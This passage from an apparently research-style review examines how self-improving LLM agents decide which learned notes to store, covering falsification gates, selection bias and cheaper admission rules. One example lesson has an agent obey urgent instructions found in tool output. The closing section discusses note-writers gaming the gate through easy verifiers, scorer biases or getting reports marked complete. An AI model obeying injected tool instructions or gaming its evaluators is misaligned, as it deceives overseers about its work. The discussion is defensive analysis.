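The software then temporarily adds the hypothesis to the agent's memory and runs three sets of cases. By default, it uses 8 target cases, where the lesson should help; 16 falsification cases, which are likely to expose a lesson that is too broad; and 16 regression cases, which the agent already solves. The falsification cases include tasks at the edge of the precondition, tasks just outside it, and decoys that look similar but need a different response. With about eight cases to run, choosing them this way exposed roughly twice as many bad lessons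 as choosing at random.

Let $\Delta_h(x)$ be the score on case $x$ with hypothesis $h$ minus the score without it. The gate calculates three statistics:

$$\hat G = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \Delta_h(x), \qquad \hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{\text{failures in } F}{|F|}, \qquad \hat D_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} \max\big(0, -\Delta_h(x)\big).$$

Here $T$, $F$ and $R$ are the target, falsification and regression sets. A falsification case counts as a failure if the score drops or the expected effect doesn't appear. Regression damage counts only losses, so a gain on one old task can't hide a loss on another. The software commits the hypothesis to the store if

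$$\hat G \ge 0.03, \qquad \hat P_{\text{fail}} \le 0.05 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat D_{\text{reg}} \le 0.01.$$

These thresholds are stricter about falsification failures than they look, and looser about target gains. One failure in 16 is 6.25%, so the default gate allows no falsification failures. If each target case is scored right or wrong, a net gain of one case in eight is 12.5 points, well above the 3-point minimum.

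If a lesson helps but fails on look-alikes, its precondition can be narrowed once, provided that a simple condition separates the failures from the successes. One agent learned to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". This lesson raised the target score by 10.4 points but failed three of 16 falsification cases, some of which asked for a second event or a cancellation. The narrower version applies only when exactly one event matches and the user wants to change its time. It still raised the score by 7.6 points, failed no falsification cases, and was added to the store. Another lesson told the agent to obey urgent instructions that appear in a tool's output. It also improved some target cases but failed five of 16 falsification cases. No simple condition could separate those failures from the successes, so the software rejected the lesson.

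### Did the gate keep bad notes out?

The table compares FGSE with the strongest alternative note-keeping method that used the same model. ACE maintains a playbook of advice, CER reuses experience from web tasks, and A-Mem organises linked notes. A harmful commitment is a stored note that makes the agent do worse on held-out cases.

| Model | Method | Target gain | Falsification failures | Regression damage | Harmful commitments |
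|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | ACE | 10.8% | 11.6% | 3.3% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | FGSE | 12.9% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | CER | 9.1% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | FGSE | 12.1% | 5.5% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | A-Mem | 9.9% | 13.2% | 3.8% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | FGSE | 12.5% | 6.2% | 1.8% | 4.5% |

With each model, FGSE had less than half the rate of falsification failures and at most about half the rate of harmful commitments. The agent also solved more tasks. With DeepSeek-V3.1, it completed 78.8% of the goals in AppWorld's simulated apps, compared with 68.2% for ACE.

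The exact rates call for some caution. A breakdown by benchmark gives 14 harmful-commitment rates, ranging from 1.9% to 13.1%. Ten of them are above the headline rate of 3.6%, which is hard to reconcile unless the breakdown and the headline rate cover different notes. The comparison also lists harmful-update rates for plain tool-calling agents, which normally write no notes, and doesn't explain where those updates came from.

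Removing parts of the gate gives a better idea of what matters. Harmful commitments rose from 3.6% to 10.6% without falsification cases, to 8.1% without regression cases, and to 11.3% when the agent stored ordinary text instead of structured hypotheses. Removing a check almost inevitably increases the failures it is meant to prevent, so the effect on task success is more informative. On WebArena's website tasks, success fell from 39.8% to 37.4% without falsification cases and to 35.6% without structured hypotheses. Writing down when a note applies may therefore help at least as much as testing it.

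In one run, FGSE stored 104 of 380 candidate notes and rejected 101 that had met the minimum target gain. The rejected notes failed an average of 22.8% of their falsification cases, so selecting on benefit alone would have kept about twice as many notes, half of them risky. FGSE also monitors stored notes and stops retrieving those that repeatedly miss their expected effect. Without monitoring, violations after storage rose from 3.1% to 10.6%.

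### What 16 clean cases can establish

If a note passes 16 falsification cases without a failure, its true failure rate on such cases could still be about 17%, because a note with that rate would pass all 16 about 5% of the time ($0.83^{16} \approx 0.05$). Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% would take 59 cases without a failure.

Tang and colleagues prove that a committed note meets its limits with high probability, but their proof covers a stricter gate than the one in their main experiments. The stricter gate applies the thresholds to the pessimistic ends of confidence intervals and requires fresh cases for the final decision. With three candidate lessons and an overall error rate of 5%, split evenly among the three statistics, a note would need about 200 clean falsification cases to pass. The guarantee applies only to cases like those the software generates. If real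 tasks differ from them, the failure rate can be higher by as much as the difference between the two distributions.

The zero-failure rule also works only if results hardly vary between runs. If chance alone made one case in ten fail, even an excellent note would have only a $0.9^{16} \approx 19\%$ chance of passing the falsification set. Using the same random seeds with and without the note, as Tang and colleagues do where they can, reduces this problem. At the support desk, the manager would probably have to allow a few failures and use many more cases.

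### How useless notes get through

A gate that tests many notes will let some through by luck. Suppose the manager tests 100 useless notes on 20 tickets each. On any ticket, adding a note has a 10% chance of turning a failure into a success and a 10% chance of doing the opposite. The net change $X$ then has a mean of zero and a variance of $20 \times 0.2 = 4$, so its standard deviation is two tickets. If the manager keeps every note with a net gain of two or more,

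$$P(X \ge 2) \approx 0.22,$$

and about 22 useless notes enter the store. Their average measured gain is 2.7 tickets out of 20, or about 13.5 points, although their true gain is zero.

Running the same 20 tickets again may not expose these notes, because a note that happened to suit two of those tickets will probably suit them again. On 20 fresh tickets, the average gain of the 22 notes should be about zero, and only about five would pass.

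Fresh tickets matter just as much when some of the notes are good. Say ten of the 100 notes are useful, each turning a failure into a success on 25% of tickets and doing the opposite on 5%. The expected numbers are:

| Notes remaining | Useful | Useless |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 10 | 90 |
| After 20 tickets | 8.7 | 19.9 |
| After 20 fresh tickets | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| After 20 more fresh tickets | 6.5 | 1.0 |

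More than two-thirds of the notes stored after passing a single test are useless. Testing each note that passes two more times removes nearly all of the useless ones and increases the total number of tests by only about 40%, because most notes fail the first test.

One alternative is a stricter threshold. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) accept a change to an agent's instruction file only if its wins outnumber its losses by enough to pass a one-sided sign test. Eight wins and no losses is enough, but five wins and three losses is not. With the invented notes above, such a test at the 5% level would admit fewer than one of the 90 useless notes, but only about three of the ten useful ones.

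Choosing the best of several versions adds to the problem. If $K$ useless versions have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best one appears to gain about $\kappa_K \sigma$, where $\kappa_K$ is 1.03 for four versions and 1.77 for 16. With $\sigma$ equal to two tickets, the best of 16 useless versions would appear to help the agent solve 3.5 more tickets out of 20.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much scores overstated accuracy when models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the version with the best score. When the same 16 cases were used in every round, the final score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out cases. With 256 cases, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 new cases removed the average bias in the reported gain, but single estimates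 were still off by about 6 points. The experiment tested instructions rather than notes, but keeping notes based on their test scores involves the same selection step.

Testing notes on fresh cases corrects the measurement but doesn't improve the notes themselves. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites improved on the version they would have replaced. None of the stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tested reliably led to better final instructions than keeping whichever version scored higher.

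Wang and colleagues found the opposite. Their gate had the highest final score in all 20 combinations of benchmark and model. The largest improvement they highlight, from 34.15% to 48.78% on a mathematics benchmark, would fit a rise from 14 to 20 correct answers out of 41. Individual results may therefore be noisy, but the consistent lead across combinations is harder to attribute to noise. Their result may differ because their gate also limits how many already-solved cases a change may break. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) offers some support for this, since removing its own limit on regressions lowered scores in all nine settings, by 6.4 points on average. *FINSKILLOPS* (2026), which describes an agent that answers questions about company filings, allows no regressions on a protected set.

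### Cheaper ways to decide

FGSE typically makes 20 to 40 verifier calls per candidate. If that also held in the run that kept 104 of 380 candidates, each stored note cost roughly 70 to 150 calls, plus the agent's work on every case. Other rules avoid most of these runs:

| Rule | Basis for the decision | Reported extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Helps-and-hurts counter | Results of ordinary tasks after the note enters the store | None for the counter itself, but a model has to judge each task |
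| Review before storage | Votes by two models that read the existing logs | About 6% more tokens while building the store |
| MemTrial | Differences among eight drafts of each decision | Eight times the drafts, about $0.05 per decision on one benchmark |

None of these costs is per admitted note, so they aren't directly comparable with the figure for FGSE.

In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026) store each note from the start and count its uses, helps and hurts. A note gets a help when the agent reads it before a success and a hurt when the agent reads it before a failure. The software can remove notes that keep accumulating hurts. Like all success-based credit, these counts do not separate a note's effect from the difficulty of the tasks it was used for.

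The agent's own model also judges whether each attempt succeeded, and it can be very strict. In one run on airline tasks, it passed only 6% of attempts although 66% of tasks had succeeded, which would give most notes debits whether or not they were good. Asgari and colleagues didn't test the counter separately. Removing the whole memory lowered success by an average of 6.4 points, but results varied widely, and the agent did better without memory in two of five repeats. The clearest benefit came from giving the agent a second attempt.

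*Beyond Self-Reflection* has models review each note before it is stored. Two different models attempt each task twice, and a third compares the four logs and proposes notes. Both of the first two models must then approve a note for it to be kept, and the task is not rerun. In the earlier comparison with human verdicts, this method raised the share of correct notes from 80% to 96.5%.

Adding the vote raised success on repeated shop tasks from 87.1% to 88.6%, a difference of about two tasks. On held-out customer-service tasks, the full method reached 85.1%, compared with 76.4% without notes and 81.1% for the best alternative. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the vote. Such a review is a worthwhile way to remove false notes, but it can't show whether a true note changes anything, because the agent never tries the note.

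MemTrial, the portfolio agent that drafts each decision eight times with different combinations of four notes, stores every note and tests the notes' estimated values before acting on them. Before each new date, Wu and colleagues use past drafts to predict what each note will contribute, and afterwards compare the prediction with the measured contribution. The agent acts on the values only after at least ten such comparisons, and only if the correlation between predictions and results is significantly positive. Otherwise, it stays close to a portfolio that divides the money equally. Because each prediction is tested on a new date, fitting past data is not enough to pass.

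In a simulation with notes of known quality, notes passed the test on only 2% to 3% of decisions when they had no useful signal, and on up to 85% when they mattered a lot. On two of the three real benchmarks, notes passed on fewer than 1% of decisions. On the third, they passed on about 15%, and following the notes there did no better than the fallback. Requiring a successful prediction therefore seems to protect well against useless notes, but these experiments don't show a gain from useful ones in real markets.

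Other systems predict a note's value without trial runs. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) scores five features of each candidate, including its reliability and redundancy, and *Learning What to Remember* (2026) estimates a candidate's value on at most nine recent queries. These rules could leave fewer notes to test in trial runs.

### When the gate becomes the target

All of this assumes that developers don't train the writer to get its notes admitted. Such training would reinforce whatever passes, including text that fits only the gate's particular test cases or exploits its scorer's biases. This is plausible, since Ye and colleagues already train a writer on how much its notes measurably help with three similar questions.

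FGSE has a weakness here because the same model proposes the lesson, its precondition and its verifier. The software builds falsification cases around that precondition. A trained writer could learn to choose preconditions for which the software finds no difficult look-alikes, or verifiers that are easy to satisfy. Even without such training, Note B could pass if the judging model is the verifier. The note's expected effect would be that the report gets marked complete, and the gate would confirm that effect. The manager should therefore choose the verifier independently of the writer.

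*HarnessEvolve* (2026) addresses one form of gaming with a separate model that rejects updates containing failed test questions and their answers. A broader defense is to hide the gate's cases from the writer, replace them regularly, and have an independent scorer grade them. Hiding the cases makes it harder to store their answers, and replacing them limits what a writer can learn from repeated acceptances and rejections. The independent scorer removes the benefit of flattering the usual one. But replacing the cases uses up a lot of them. If every candidate needs 40 new tickets, a desk with 3,000 suitable tickets a month can test only 75 candidates a month.

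Hidden cases reveal inflated gains, as Hu and Tang found. In *VeriHarness* (2026), held-out grades, which the process proposing updates never saw, sometimes fell after updates chosen for their development scores. *A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent* (2026) reports a similar reversal, with a gain of 0.006 on the gate's own cases and a loss of 0.049 on 60 fresh tasks, though a loss that small could be chance. In *EvoMoSkill*, removing the check on held-out cases lowered final scores in five of six settings on two benchmarks and raised them by 3 points in the sixth.

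There is much less evidence for rotation, which means drawing new cases every round. Hu and Tang tried it in one setting with three runs, and the final gain was no larger.

When Tang and colleagues scored with a judging model instead of programs and database checks, harmful commitments rose from 3.6% to 9.4%. This supports using a scorer with access to better evidence. *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026) also argues that tests an agent generates for itself can be gamed and don't replace a hidden verifier.

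Tang and colleagues and Hu and Tang both used models with fixed weights, so their results concern selection among notes or instructions from models that hadn't been trained to pass the test for keeping them. The results don't show whether hidden, rotating and independently scored cases would remain reliable if the model writing the notes or instructions were trained to pass them.
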